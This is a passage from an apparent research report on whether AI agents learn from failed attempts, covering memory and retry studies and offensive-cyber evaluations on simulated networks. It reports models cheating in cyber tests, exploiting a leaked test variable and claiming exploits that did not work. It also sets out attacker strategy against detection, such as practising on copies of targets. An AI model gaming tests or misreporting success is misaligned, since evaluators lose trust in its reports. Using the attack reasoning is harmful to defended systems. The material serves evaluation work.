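The signal increased the gain in every row, but its effect on eventual success was statistically significant only for Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models started at about 24% in both conditions and ended near 50% with the signal and 33% without it.

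Much of this difference seems to come from persistence. A run ended early if a separate model judged that three submissions in a row were equivalent. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of runs without the signal ended this way because the models settled on an answer, compared with 46% of runs with it. Successful runs on this benchmark took slightly more submissions with the signal than without it. A model told that its answer is wrong keeps producing new ones, and these extra tries may account for more of the gain than anything it learned from the failed ones.

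McFadyen and colleagues also reanalyzed their recorded runs to compare one long run with ten separate runs that each got a tenth of the tokens.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtook one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
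| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

At the full budget, ten short runs did better than one long run on every benchmark. But on the three that involve files and tools, the long run was ahead until the budget had nearly reached its maximum. A coding agent may need a million tokens just to understand a program, and a fresh start discards that work. This is the same loss of partial progress as in the five-stage example, and it has little to do with whether the agent learns from a failed submission.

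The large advantages for short runs on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam come partly from the stopping rule. Most unsuccessful runs on these benchmarks stopped because answers repeated, while tokens remained, so ten runs would usually use more of the shared budget than one. The newest models also gained the least from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones, though the study used only twelve FrontierMath problems.

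### Why studies of sequential and parallel sampling disagree

Researchers have studied the same choice with single answers instead of agent sessions. A model writes each new answer with earlier ones in its context in sequential sampling, and writes every answer independently in parallel sampling. Two papers from April 2026 have opposite conclusions about which is better.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that parallel sampling performed better than sequential sampling. They tested Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on 30 competition mathematics problems and 167 programming problems, generating the same number of answers with each method. For parallel sampling, they chose the final answer by majority vote in mathematics and by a set of tests in programming.

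In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) found that revising one program worked better than writing several independently. Their model, trained from Seed-OSS-36B, wrote a program, then criticized and revised it for up to 16 rounds. With 160,000 tokens per problem, it solved about 49% of 456 hard programming problems, compared with 45% when it used the same number of tokens to write answers in parallel. Further revision stopped improving the results at about 55%, after 500,000 tokens. Sixteen separate chains of revisions, using 7.6 million tokens in total, reached 61%.

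Differences in feedback explain a large part of the disagreement. In mathematics, Gu and colleagues asked the model only to answer again or to look for problems in its last answer, so it had no outside evidence that the answer was wrong. In programming, some chains received error messages from a few public tests, but a chain ended when its program passed those tests, even if it would have failed the hidden ones. When the researchers also supplied errors from the hidden tests, sequential sampling caught up for all but the smallest of the three models, which had 7 billion parameters. Small models may be unable to act on good feedback. In the Seq@K study, for example, Qwen3 Coder Flash kept resubmitting the same program.

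The ByteDance model needed no outside feedback because it had learned to judge programs by labeling about 160,000 candidate solutions as correct or incorrect during training. Further training on the full cycle of writing, judging and revising raised the final score only from about 60% to 61%, so learning to recognize mistakes seems to have mattered more than practice in fixing them.

Budget size explains less. Gu and colleagues measured budget by the number of answers, and their models thought much less about each answer when they could see previous ones. With the whole history in context, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged fewer than 2,000 thinking tokens on the eighth answer. Sequential sampling therefore used less computation for the same number of answers. But Gemini's programming score stayed flat as the history grew, so more of these answers would probably not have helped. The models could also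 think at length about each independent answer, so those answers were not too short to succeed, as they can be when an evaluator splits a fixed budget.

The result also depends on how the final answer is chosen. The ByteDance model used its own judgment to pick among its parallel answers. In a test with an earlier version of the model, this method picked a correct program from eight candidates for about 48% of problems, although at least one candidate was correct for 54%. The full system's 61% was no higher than the share of problems that the underlying model solved at least once in 16 fresh attempts, which would use about a million tokens instead of 7.6 million. Someone who can tell when an attempt has worked, as most intruders can, could therefore get the same result with fewer tokens by starting fresh. A perfect check would improve the sequential results too, so these figures don't show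 that fresh attempts are better at every budget.

Gu and colleagues attribute the weakness of sequential sampling to lost variety. They ruled out two other explanations. When they chose among the sequential answers in the same way as the parallel ones, the gap narrowed in some tests but never closed. When they put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of each problem, accuracy stayed between 61% and 63%, so a longer context was not enough to cause the harm.

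The sequential answers were more alike than the parallel ones for every model. In one chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program in its fifth, seventh and eighth answers, even though it kept failing the same public test. Similarity alone doesn't prove that copying caused the failures, because a chain that has found the right answer will also repeat it. But sequential sampling trailed parallel sampling most clearly where the models had the least reason to change their answers.

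Retries can also increase variety. In *ReAPO*, Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues (2026) told small models, of up to 4 billion parameters, when an answer was wrong and that they should try something else. During training, the share of second answers that exactly matched the failed first answer fell almost to zero. Even before training, these retries needed fewer attempts than independent sampling to reach the same success rate. However, a different answer can still come from the same faulty method, and the result may not hold for long chains of retries, since most chains had only two attempts.

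These studies suggest that how much a model varies its answers depends on feedback. A model tends to stay close to its old answer if that is all it sees, but being told the answer is wrong gives it a reason to try something else. The 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam fits this account, since the correctness signal kept models from settling on an answer. Informative errors can also guide the next answer as well as make it different. Feedback explains the disagreement between the studies better than budget size or context length does.

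### Separating learning from extra tries across tasks

Some researchers test memory that an agent carries from one task to the next. As with a retry chain, the agent's scores may rise over time for reasons other than learning. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes controls for this in its study of agents that write programs for robots. The simulated tasks range from lifting a cube to sorting cluttered objects.

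In one condition, the agent has a single long session per task, usually an hour. In another, it has three fresh sessions of 20 minutes each, and the best program counts. In a third, it has one long session and can also use a library of code and written memories from earlier tasks. The advantage of the library over extra tries then splits into two parts:

library − best of three = (long session − best of three) + (library − long session)

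The first bracket measures the value of working longer without a restart, and the second measures the value of inherited experience. A separate program tests each finished policy on starting positions the agent never saw, but Wang and colleagues report that some agents got around this separation, for example by reading object shapes from the simulator's files.

Whether one long session beat several short ones depended on how quickly a model got its first success. On RoboLab, the hardest set, the long sessions lasted two hours, twice as long as on the other sets. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash typically had a first success after 21 and 36 minutes, and for them three 40-minute sessions beat one long session by 1.6 and 2.8 points. Three other models typically needed 60 to 90 minutes, and splitting the time lowered their scores by 5 to 24 points. Kimi K3, one of these three, submitted a program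 in only 10% of its 40-minute sessions, compared with 68% of its two-hour sessions. A long session can beat several restarts even without any learning from failure, because the restarts end too soon.

The library's effect varied even for a single model. On RoboLab, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% with no library, 42.4% with the library it had built itself and 60.6% with one that another model had built. Its own library didn't help and may have hurt slightly. The conditions had equal time on each task, but an agent with a library also drew on the time spent on earlier tasks, so the total budgets were unequal.

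*Hippo*, the method behind the retry figures at the start of this section, also carries lessons between tasks. It runs eight attempts at a task, compares the failures with any successes, and records which decisions determined the outcome. Across all five WebArena websites, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 72.9% of attempts with this memory and 64.2% without it. Two older memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, left its success rate almost unchanged, at 64.0% and 64.4%.

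The gain looks different by the standard that Song and colleagues propose. On the four websites for which they give retry figures, an attempt with *Hippo* succeeded 71.8% of the time on average, while eight fresh attempts without memory solved 73.6% of those tasks at least once. The memory is clearly useful to an employer who needs an assistant to succeed the first time, but the first-attempt gain gives an attacker who can make eight attempts and needs only one to work no more than plain repetition would. Eight attempts with the memory might do better, and that comparison matters most to such an attacker.

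### When memory helped, made no difference or hurt

Memory helped most when an agent could succeed but did so unreliably. Wang and colleagues compared scores with and without a library for 25 combinations of model and task set. The library added an average of 12 points where the model scored between 30% and 80% without it. It added 0.9 points above 80%, where there was little left to gain, and 3 points below 30%. The weakest models wrote little worth saving and often ignored what they had. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used code from its library in only a fifth of its RoboLab programs.

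An agent that repeatedly fails a task can sometimes succeed reliably once it has one missing fact. On a simulated GitLab site, GPT-5.6 Sol had to create a project and add two people to it, and it succeeded in one of eight attempts. By comparing those attempts, *Hippo* found that a link labeled as an invitation to team members led only to documentation, and it recorded a note saying where the real membership page was. Without memory, the model had failed all eight attempts at each of four similar tasks, but with the note it succeeded every time. Song and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a note makes such a difference.

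That note came from a set of attempts that included a success. Notes from failures alone helped much less. When most of the earlier attempts had succeeded, the notes raised success on later tasks by 23 points on average. When most had failed but at least one had succeeded, they raised it by 13 points, and when all had failed, by only 3.3. The last group probably had a larger share of harder tasks, which would explain part of the difference. But a retry chain ends at its first success, so an agent in a chain can learn only from failures. Unless it gets informative feedback or has partial progress to save, its notes may be the least useful kind.

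Memory made little or no difference when the agent would have found the answer in a few fresh attempts, or when the agent lacked the skill to use what it had saved. Memory hurt when it kept the agent on a bad approach, as in ALFWorld, where reflections helped for two retries and then stopped helping.

Memory also hurt performance when poor notes accumulated. Song and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol periodically as it worked through a long series of software tasks. With Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, its success rate rose at first but eventually fell below the rate without memory, as the stores grew to 270 and 665 entries. *Hippo*, which deletes entries when it replaces them, held 83 at the same point, and its success rate remained higher than that of the agent without memory.

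Besides deletion, the way *Hippo* wrote and revised its memory also affected the results. On WebArena, the model succeeded 64.2% of the time without memory. A version of *Hippo* that summarized each attempt separately and never deleted anything lowered the rate to 61.3%. Comparing the attempts before writing a lesson raised it to 70.1%, still without deletions. When the model could also rewrite old entries freely, the rate dropped to 54.6%, almost ten points lower than without memory.

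## Repeated attempts in offensive cybersecurity

An agent gains most from retries when it can tell that an attempt has failed and start again from the same state. Attacks on computer systems often meet both conditions. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that someone who decrypts a message or reads a protected file usually knows at once that the attack worked. Attackers can also afford repeated attempts, since ransomware alone brings them an estimated billion dollars or more a year.

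Whether the attacker can start again depends on the target. The attacker can restore or copy a resettable target, such as a program on their own machine, so every attempt begins from the same state. A reactive target changes after an attempt. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, or a network may block the address an attack came from. Wei and colleagues treat a reactive target as allowing only one attempt, so the attacker has to practice elsewhere first. Many real systems fall between these two cases and tolerate a few failures.

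An agent can misjudge whether it has succeeded, even when success may be easy to see. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the transcripts of 360 runs in which three AI systems tried to exploit 20 publicly known software flaws. The systems reported 132 successes, of which only 69 met the criteria. In one false success, the agent received an error message and carried on as if its command had worked. In others, it guessed the answer or found it by a route unrelated to the flaw. A real attacker might accept a lucky guess, but an agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded has no reason to try again. Capture-the-flag exercises avoid this problem because a program checks the hidden string that the agent submits.

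### Five ways to improve an agent for under $36

Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve an agent with a small budget and no outside help. They limited the attacker to eight hours on one H100, a processor for AI work, and priced that time at under $36. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model from 2024 that anyone can download.

The main tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from a competition for high school students. The researchers removed ten faulty puzzles, kept 54 for practice and tested the agent on the other 36. With a limit of 20 turns per attempt, the agent solved an average of 58% of the test puzzles on the first attempt.

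They then tried five kinds of improvement. The results below follow from the paper's counts of unsolved puzzles.

| Method | What the attacker does | Share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Makes more fresh attempts | 58% in one attempt, 81% within ten |
| Longer attempts | Allows more turns per attempt | 48% with 10 turns, 55% with 20, 58% with 30 |
| Prompt refinement | Adds advice to the prompt after each failure | 55% in one attempt, 81% within ten |
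| Self-training | Trains the model on its own successes at the practice puzzles | 53–54% in one attempt |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign the steps the agent follows | 63% in one attempt |

The unimproved agent appears as both 55% and 58% because the two figures come from different samples of runs. The first and third methods repeatedly attempt the same puzzle, so they need a target that can be reset. The other three could also help an attacker who gets only one attempt.

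The best result within the budget was over 81% of the puzzles solved, compared with 58% for the baseline, a relative gain of more than 40%. Wei and colleagues also report that a short round of self-training improved results on the test puzzles, but their failure counts show no improvement. Longer training made the agent's solutions less varied, and the agent got stuck repeating itself about twice as often.

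Prompt refinement is a simple retry chain that works much like Reflexion. After each failure, the model writes one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. Wei and colleagues found that this beat plain resampling and argue that evaluations based on pass@k therefore understate the threat.

| Attempts made | Puzzles unsolved, plain resampling | Puzzles unsolved, prompt refinement |
|---|---|---|
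| 1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

The advice helped most on the second attempt, which solved 31% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 24% for a fresh attempt. Refinement's lead was a little less than one puzzle out of 36 after five attempts, and it fell to a third of a puzzle after ten.

That lead could disappear if both methods used the same share of the budget. The researchers estimate that the eight-hour budget allows at most 15 refined attempts or 33 plain ones, so ten refined attempts use about as much of it as 22 plain ones. The tenth plain attempt still solved another 0.3 puzzles on average, so one or two more would probably have closed the gap. Wei and colleagues nevertheless rank refinement first within the full budget. Their counts support a small advantage for refinement at equal numbers of attempts, similar to the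 gains from reflections in the browser and shopping tasks, but don't show which method solves more puzzles with the same share of the budget.

The advice may also have contributed little to the successful retry that the paper gives as an example. The agent had to decode a short text, and the advice recommended making lists of likely keys. The agent found the answer by shifting every letter by the same amount, which the advice had not suggested.

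The model was small by current standards and the puzzles were easy. In a typical attempt at two harder sets, the same agent failed about 97% of the 200 tasks in one and 94% of the 40 tasks in the other. The researchers tried prompt refinement only on the high school puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show how much refinement would help on tasks that an agent almost never solves.

### Notes on ground already covered

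*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University of Virginia that found no benefit from notes. The trial tested two versions of PentestGPT, a system for penetration testing. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In the older version, the model Kimi K2.5 chose the commands, and a person typed them in without changing the plan. The newer version worked by itself, using Claude Opus 4.8.

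The researchers gave each version a place to record which parts of the target it had already examined. These notes were meant to stop agents from repeatedly exploring the same parts, a problem developers had blamed on lost memory. The notes started empty in every trial, so they carried information within an attempt but not from a failed attempt to the next. The experiment therefore tested a kind of persistent memory that a retry chain might use, but it did not test a retry chain.

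| Version and practice machine | Solved without notes | Solved with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Older, Metasploitable 2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Older, Bob | 0 of 1 | Not tested |
| Older, Tr0ll | 0 of 2 | Not tested |
| Newer, Metasploitable 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Newer, Bob | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Newer, Tr0ll | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Wherever the researchers tested the agent both with and without notes, it succeeded every time without them, so notes could not raise its success rate. The researchers did not give notes to the older agent on the two machines where it never succeeded. The newer agent never repeated an exploration task in these trials, so the problem the notes were meant to solve did not arise. Lovelace and colleagues call this the central limitation of the experiment with the newer agent.

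The samples were also very small, with one to five trials per condition. Three successes in three trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 37%. Differences in efficiency are just as hard to interpret. On Tr0ll, the newer agent averaged 6.3 planning decisions with notes and 9.0 without, but costs on Bob ranged from $1.84 to $10.28 even without notes. All three machines have published solutions, which the models may have seen in training.

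In the older version, the model had to update the notes after every step, which raised its average reasoning time per step from 99 to 287 seconds.

The failed trials provide evidence that planning was the limit. In all three, the older agent completed at least half of the 14 steps and had information that could have taken it further, but it kept trying small variations on one approach, for about ten rounds in one case. Memory was also a problem in one trial, where the agent spent much of its time analyzing evidence again as though it had never seen it, although the final failure came from misreading a later clue.

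The newer agent failed in a similar way on a longer target. Lovelace and colleagues ran it three times with Claude Opus 5 and no notes, and each run used up its 60 planning decisions without success. The agent kept dividing the same two services into smaller and smaller checks, and in two of the runs it never chose a way to attack. It never repeated a task with the same objective, so it had not forgotten its earlier work.

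A list of what the agent had already covered wouldn't correct that mistake, because the agent already had that information. After the failed attempt, a note to commit to a route sooner on the next one might. Nobody tested this, so the trial doesn't show whether failure-informed retry would have helped on the longer target.

The audit by Yu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often a record of failures could help. They ran every task three times with each combination of system and model, and nothing carried over between runs. In 36% of the 291 failures, the agent repeated a mistake from an earlier run, which a good note might have prevented. In 67%, it repeated a mistake from earlier in the same run, after the target or its tools had shown that the approach did not work. In 81%, it failed to turn what it knew about the flaw into a working procedure. These figures overlap because a failure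 could have several causes. Notes from earlier runs would address the first problem more directly than the other two.

### Attempts that end too soon

Agents fail some tasks only because the evaluator stops them early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when the budget per attempt rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That would be about six of the 71 tasks in the suite that McFadyen and colleagues describe. Many attackers could afford the larger budget, since the average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60.

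The token budget also changes estimates of how difficult a task the best models can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures difficulty by how long a human expert would need. At an 80% success rate, the leading models could complete tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million.

Part of this gain may come from retries within the attempt, because the models in these cyber runs learned whether they had completed the task. Models in half the runs of AISI's resubmission study also received this feedback. An evaluator who counts such a run as a single attempt is already measuring some ability to recover from failure.

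Whether a large token budget is better spent on one long attempt or many short ones depends on whether the target can be reset between attempts. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the 5% applied to every task, 25 short attempts would use the same 50 million tokens and succeed at least once 72% of the time. The short attempts would then be better on a resettable target, but if the target allowed only one attempt, a long one would be six times as likely to succeed as a short one.

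Short attempts can also have no chance of success. AISI found that no model could complete "The Last Ones," a simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Even a hundred failed attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore be no evidence of whether an attacker with a larger token budget would succeed.

### Repeated runs on simulated networks

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a practice network that an agent can attack safely. It has about 20 computers, and the full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and faces no defenders. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds results for the Chinese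 model Kimi K3, which AISI tested with CAISI, its American counterpart.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | 95% interval for the success rate | Chance of a success in ten new attempts at the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | 65% |

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, and the intervals for all three models overlap.

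The success rate leaves out how many steps an agent completed. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. An agent that often gets halfway could gain a lot from saving its progress, as in the five-stage example, but separate attempts cannot measure that gain.

An attacker's progress can also remain on the target. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an agent that saved time and money by building on what a different model had already achieved on the same system. A target that changes after an attempt does not always become harder to attack. If the owner doesn't fully repair the damage, the next attacker starts further ahead, even without notes from the first.

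The newest results come from a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) explains that this network has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
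|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence, so an attacker with this model would hardly need retries on such a network. AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The models may therefore do much of their learning from failure within one long attempt instead of across a chain of retries.

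The results don't mean that the public can break into well-defended companies with these models. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol also concern only one model with one set-up, and its successors solved the same range every time they completed a run.

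### When a failure can end the campaign

On all these ranges, a failed attempt uses up only the agent's time and tokens. On a reactive target, a failure may also end the campaign (the attacker's whole series of attempts at that target), for instance because the defenders notice it and shut the attacker out. In a simple model of this risk, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the campaign with probability d.

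Let S be the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the campaign continues with probability 1 − d, and the attacker is then in the same position as at the start. Therefore

S = p + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × S

which gives

S = p / (p + d(1 − p))

If d is zero, the attacker can retry forever and will eventually succeed, however small p is. If d is 100%, the attacker gets only one attempt, so S equals p. The table shows some cases in between.

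| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 98% |
| 5% | 17% | 69% | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 36% | 68% |
| 100% | 1% | 10% | 30% |

Better detection helps the defender most against an attacker whose individual attempts rarely succeed. When d rises from 5% to 20%, an attacker with p = 1% eventually succeeds 5% of the time instead of 17%, but an attacker with p = 30% still succeeds 68% of the time.

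A lockout that allows a fixed number of tries has a similar effect. If the target permits five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^5, which is 5% for the weaker attacker and 83% for the stronger one. Lockouts work well against password guessing because each guess is very unlikely to be right.

An attacker can get around both defenses by practicing on a copy. If practice raises p from 1% to 30% and d is 5%, the chance of eventual success rises from 17% to 90%. Failures on the copy trigger no alarms at the real target, so the attacker can learn from as many as the budget allows. Expected cost per success describes this practice stage well, but at the real target the attacker also has to consider the chance of being shut out.

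The defender cannot undo that gain by reacting more strongly to failures. In terms of odds, the formula becomes

S / (1 − S) = (1/d) × p / (1 − p)

so eventual odds are the odds for a single attempt divided by d. Practice has multiplied those odds by about 42, and the defender would have to multiply d by the same factor to compensate, which would take it from 5% to over 200%. Even if every failure ended the campaign, the practiced attacker would succeed 30% of the time. The defender would have to make the practice less useful, for example by changing the real system so that it no longer matches the copy.

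Attackers can copy some targets more closely than others. Anyone can install a widely sold program, but an outsider may not know how a company has configured its network or how its staff respond to an alert. Wei and colleagues describe attackers who gather information about a system and then build practice tasks that imitate it. If such a copy had a 50% chance of being good enough to raise p to 30%, and otherwise did not help the attacker, the chance of eventual success would be about 53%.

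Learning on the real target can also help if the attacker keeps the progress made in each failed attempt. In the five-stage example, the agent has a 30% chance of passing each stage on each attempt. With d at 5%, it has about a 90% chance of passing any one stage before a failure ends the campaign, and roughly a 58% chance of passing all five if it can save its progress. If it had to restart from the first stage after every failure, its chance would be under 5%. Defenders therefore benefit from removing an intruder after each failure and undoing the intruder's changes, even if they cannot prevent the next attempt.

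The model leaves out several things that could change these figures. Defenders may become more alert after each failure, so d could rise during the campaign and p could fall. They may also stop an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. If each of the 32 steps in an attack like "The Last Ones" had a 5% chance of triggering an effective response, 19% of otherwise successful attacks would reach the end.

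Attackers can also move to another target. An attacker with a 17% chance of breaking into each of ten similar companies has an 84% chance of breaking into at least one, if an alarm at one company does not warn the others. A lockout may therefore protect a particular company well but do much less to stop an attacker who will accept any victim.

The values of d in these examples are invented, and the range results give no estimate of d. AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. It plans to add active defenses, and RAND also calls for tests with defenders who respond.

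## Testing retry chains and stating what a model cannot do

The cyber range results come from separate attempts, so they don't show how an agent would do if it could fail, write down why, and try again. An evaluator can measure this by running the same task under two conditions that differ only in whether the agent keeps notes between attempts or has its memory wiped after every failure.

### A test with two arms

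The test needs a target that can be reset and a limit of, say, ten attempts. The agent makes its first attempt without any memory. If it fails, the evaluator restores the target and continues from that failure twice, once with an agent that knows nothing about the failure and once with an agent that has written notes on it. Each arm runs until it succeeds or reaches ten attempts, including the first. The evaluator then deletes all the notes and starts the next pair.

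Bai and colleagues shared the first attempt between methods in this way, so that a lucky first attempt can't give one method an advantage. Sharing also saves a little money, since twenty pairs need at most 380 attempts instead of 400.

Writing and reading notes takes tokens, so the two arms cannot match in both attempts and tokens. The evaluator can still compare them at equal attempts and at equal tokens by letting the wiped arm continue past its tenth attempt until it has used as many tokens as the arm with notes.

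The notes should contain only what the agent could learn from the attempts that count. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, a note could draw on the record of earlier failures but not on new observations of the environment. An agent that could probe the target while writing its notes would get an extra, uncounted attempt.

Before the test starts, the evaluator should also list what a real attacker would see after a failure, such as an error message or a rejected password, and give the agent only that information. The agent should not receive advice based on the grader's checklist, which helped so much in the Seq@K study.

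If the wiped arm's fresh attempts often repeat one another, as they did in ALFWorld, the evaluator should raise the temperature or vary the prompt until they differ, so that the comparison is fair. The evaluator might also add a third arm, in which the agent learns only that earlier attempts failed. That would show how much of any gain comes from persistence rather than from the content of the notes.

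### What to record

For each arm, the evaluator should report the conditional success rate at every attempt and the number of series still running, since a rate of 50% means little when only two are left. The evaluator should also report cumulative success, which can be calculated from these rates, alongside the tokens, money and hours spent, including those spent on the agent's notes.

Readers also need to know whether the curve was still rising when the test ended. Suppose 14 chains reach the tenth attempt and two of them succeed on it. The conditional success rate is 14%, and there is no sign that an eleventh attempt would do worse. The result for ten attempts therefore understates what an attacker who kept trying could achieve.

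If no chain succeeds, the success curve stays flat and gives no warning. The furthest stage each attempt reached can still show progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the company's report on its tests of the model, includes AISI's results on a practice network called "Doing Life." Opus 5 never completed the attack, but its best attempt reached step 22 of 23.

Bai and colleagues also report the average number of attempts to the first success, counting an unsolved goal as seven attempts when the limit is six. This measure adds less information than it seems to, because solving more goals also lowers the average. When their scheduler lowered it by 0.65 attempts for DeepSeek on WebShop, 0.64 of that came from solving more goals and only 0.01 from solving the same goals sooner.

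The evaluator can compare the arms by counting the pairs in which only one arm succeeded. If notes made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favor either arm. Six such pairs that all favor the notes would be fairly convincing, because a split that one-sided happens by chance only 3% of the time. With five pairs, it happens 6% of the time. A test with twenty pairs can therefore detect a large benefit from notes but may easily miss a moderate one.

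### What twenty failed chains rule out

Suppose an evaluator runs twenty chains of ten attempts and none succeeds. The attempts within a chain depend on one another, so each chain counts as a single trial. Let q be the chance that a chain succeeds within ten attempts. The zero-success bound for single attempts then applies to whole chains. The highest q compatible with twenty failures, at 95% confidence, satisfies (1 − q)^20 = 0.05, which gives

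q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

This calculation assumes nothing about how the conditional success rate changes within a chain.

Two hundred independent attempts with no success lead to the same figure by another route. They limit the per-attempt success rate to 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.5%. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is therefore at most

1 − (0.05^(1/200))^10 = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

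The second calculation gives the tenth attempt the same chance of success as the first, so it holds only for an agent that does not learn. For an agent with notes, two hundred fresh attempts give an upper limit only on the success rate of the first attempt in a chain.

Neither result supports a claim about chains of a hundred attempts. Even for an agent that does not learn, two hundred failures are compatible with a chance of success as high as 77.6% within a hundred attempts. The twenty chains give the same upper bound only if each later group of ten attempts is no more likely to succeed than the first ten. Without that assumption, the upper bound is 100%, because no chain in the test went past ten attempts.

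Extending the five-stage example to ten stages shows how badly the assumption can fail. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of passing each stage.

| Chance of completing all ten stages | Fresh attempts | Progress saved |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 attempts | 0.006% | 3.3% |
| Within 100 attempts | 0.06% | over 99.99% |

There is a 52% chance that all twenty chains of ten attempts would fail, and two hundred fresh attempts would almost certainly all fail. An evaluator would probably record no success in either arm, on a task that a chain of a hundred attempts would almost certainly complete. The evaluator would get some warning from the record of stages, because a fresh attempt passes less than half a stage on average, while a chain has passed about four after ten attempts.

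Running more chains tightens the bound only for chains of the same length, so a claim about longer chains requires testing longer chains. The bound falls below 5% after 59 failed chains and below 1% after 299. With ten attempts per chain, that is 590 and 2,990 attempts.

### How a chain test can go wrong

If notes from one chain reach the next, twenty chains can become a single chain of two hundred attempts. The evaluator then has one failed trial instead of twenty, and one failed trial rules out only success rates above 95%. Bai and colleagues cleared the memory between cases for this reason. The evaluator can also carry information between chains by watching the first few and improving the instructions for the rest. Goemans and colleagues avoid this by having evaluators refine their prompts on a separate development set.

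Answers can leak through the test environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without knowing how many do. Some earlier versions of the model worked out that only one does, from a variable in the test environment whose identifier included "single_true." An agent in a retry chain can notice such a clue once and write it down for every later attempt, whereas in separate attempts it would have to notice the clue each time.

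Agents also look for shortcuts on purpose. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's cyber evaluations, five models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of test runs, though none was told to. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6%. If that rate applied independently to each attempt, the chance of cheating at least once in ten attempts would be 74%. An agent that keeps notes could reuse a successful shortcut for the rest of the chain, so the evaluator needs to read the notes as well as the transcripts.

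These leaks mostly make an agent look too capable, but a poor memory design makes it look less capable than it is. On WebShop, the rewritten cheat sheet raised DeepSeek's score by only one point, while the scheduler raised it by 16. An evaluator who had tried only the cheat sheet might have concluded that the model could not learn from failure. Evaluators can guard against this by trying the same memory design on an easier task where good notes are known to help. If the agent gains nothing there either, the design is probably at fault.

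A test can also stop too soon because the chain has too few attempts or because each attempt has too few tokens. AISI found the second problem in some of its cyber tasks. Short attempts can leave the agent with little to write down, because it never reaches the hard part of the task.

### What developers and evaluators report

Reports from 2026 usually give the number of attempts but often leave out whether the agent kept any memory between them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is typical. It covers ExploitBench, a benchmark in which the model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The table compares ExploitBench with three other sets of tests.

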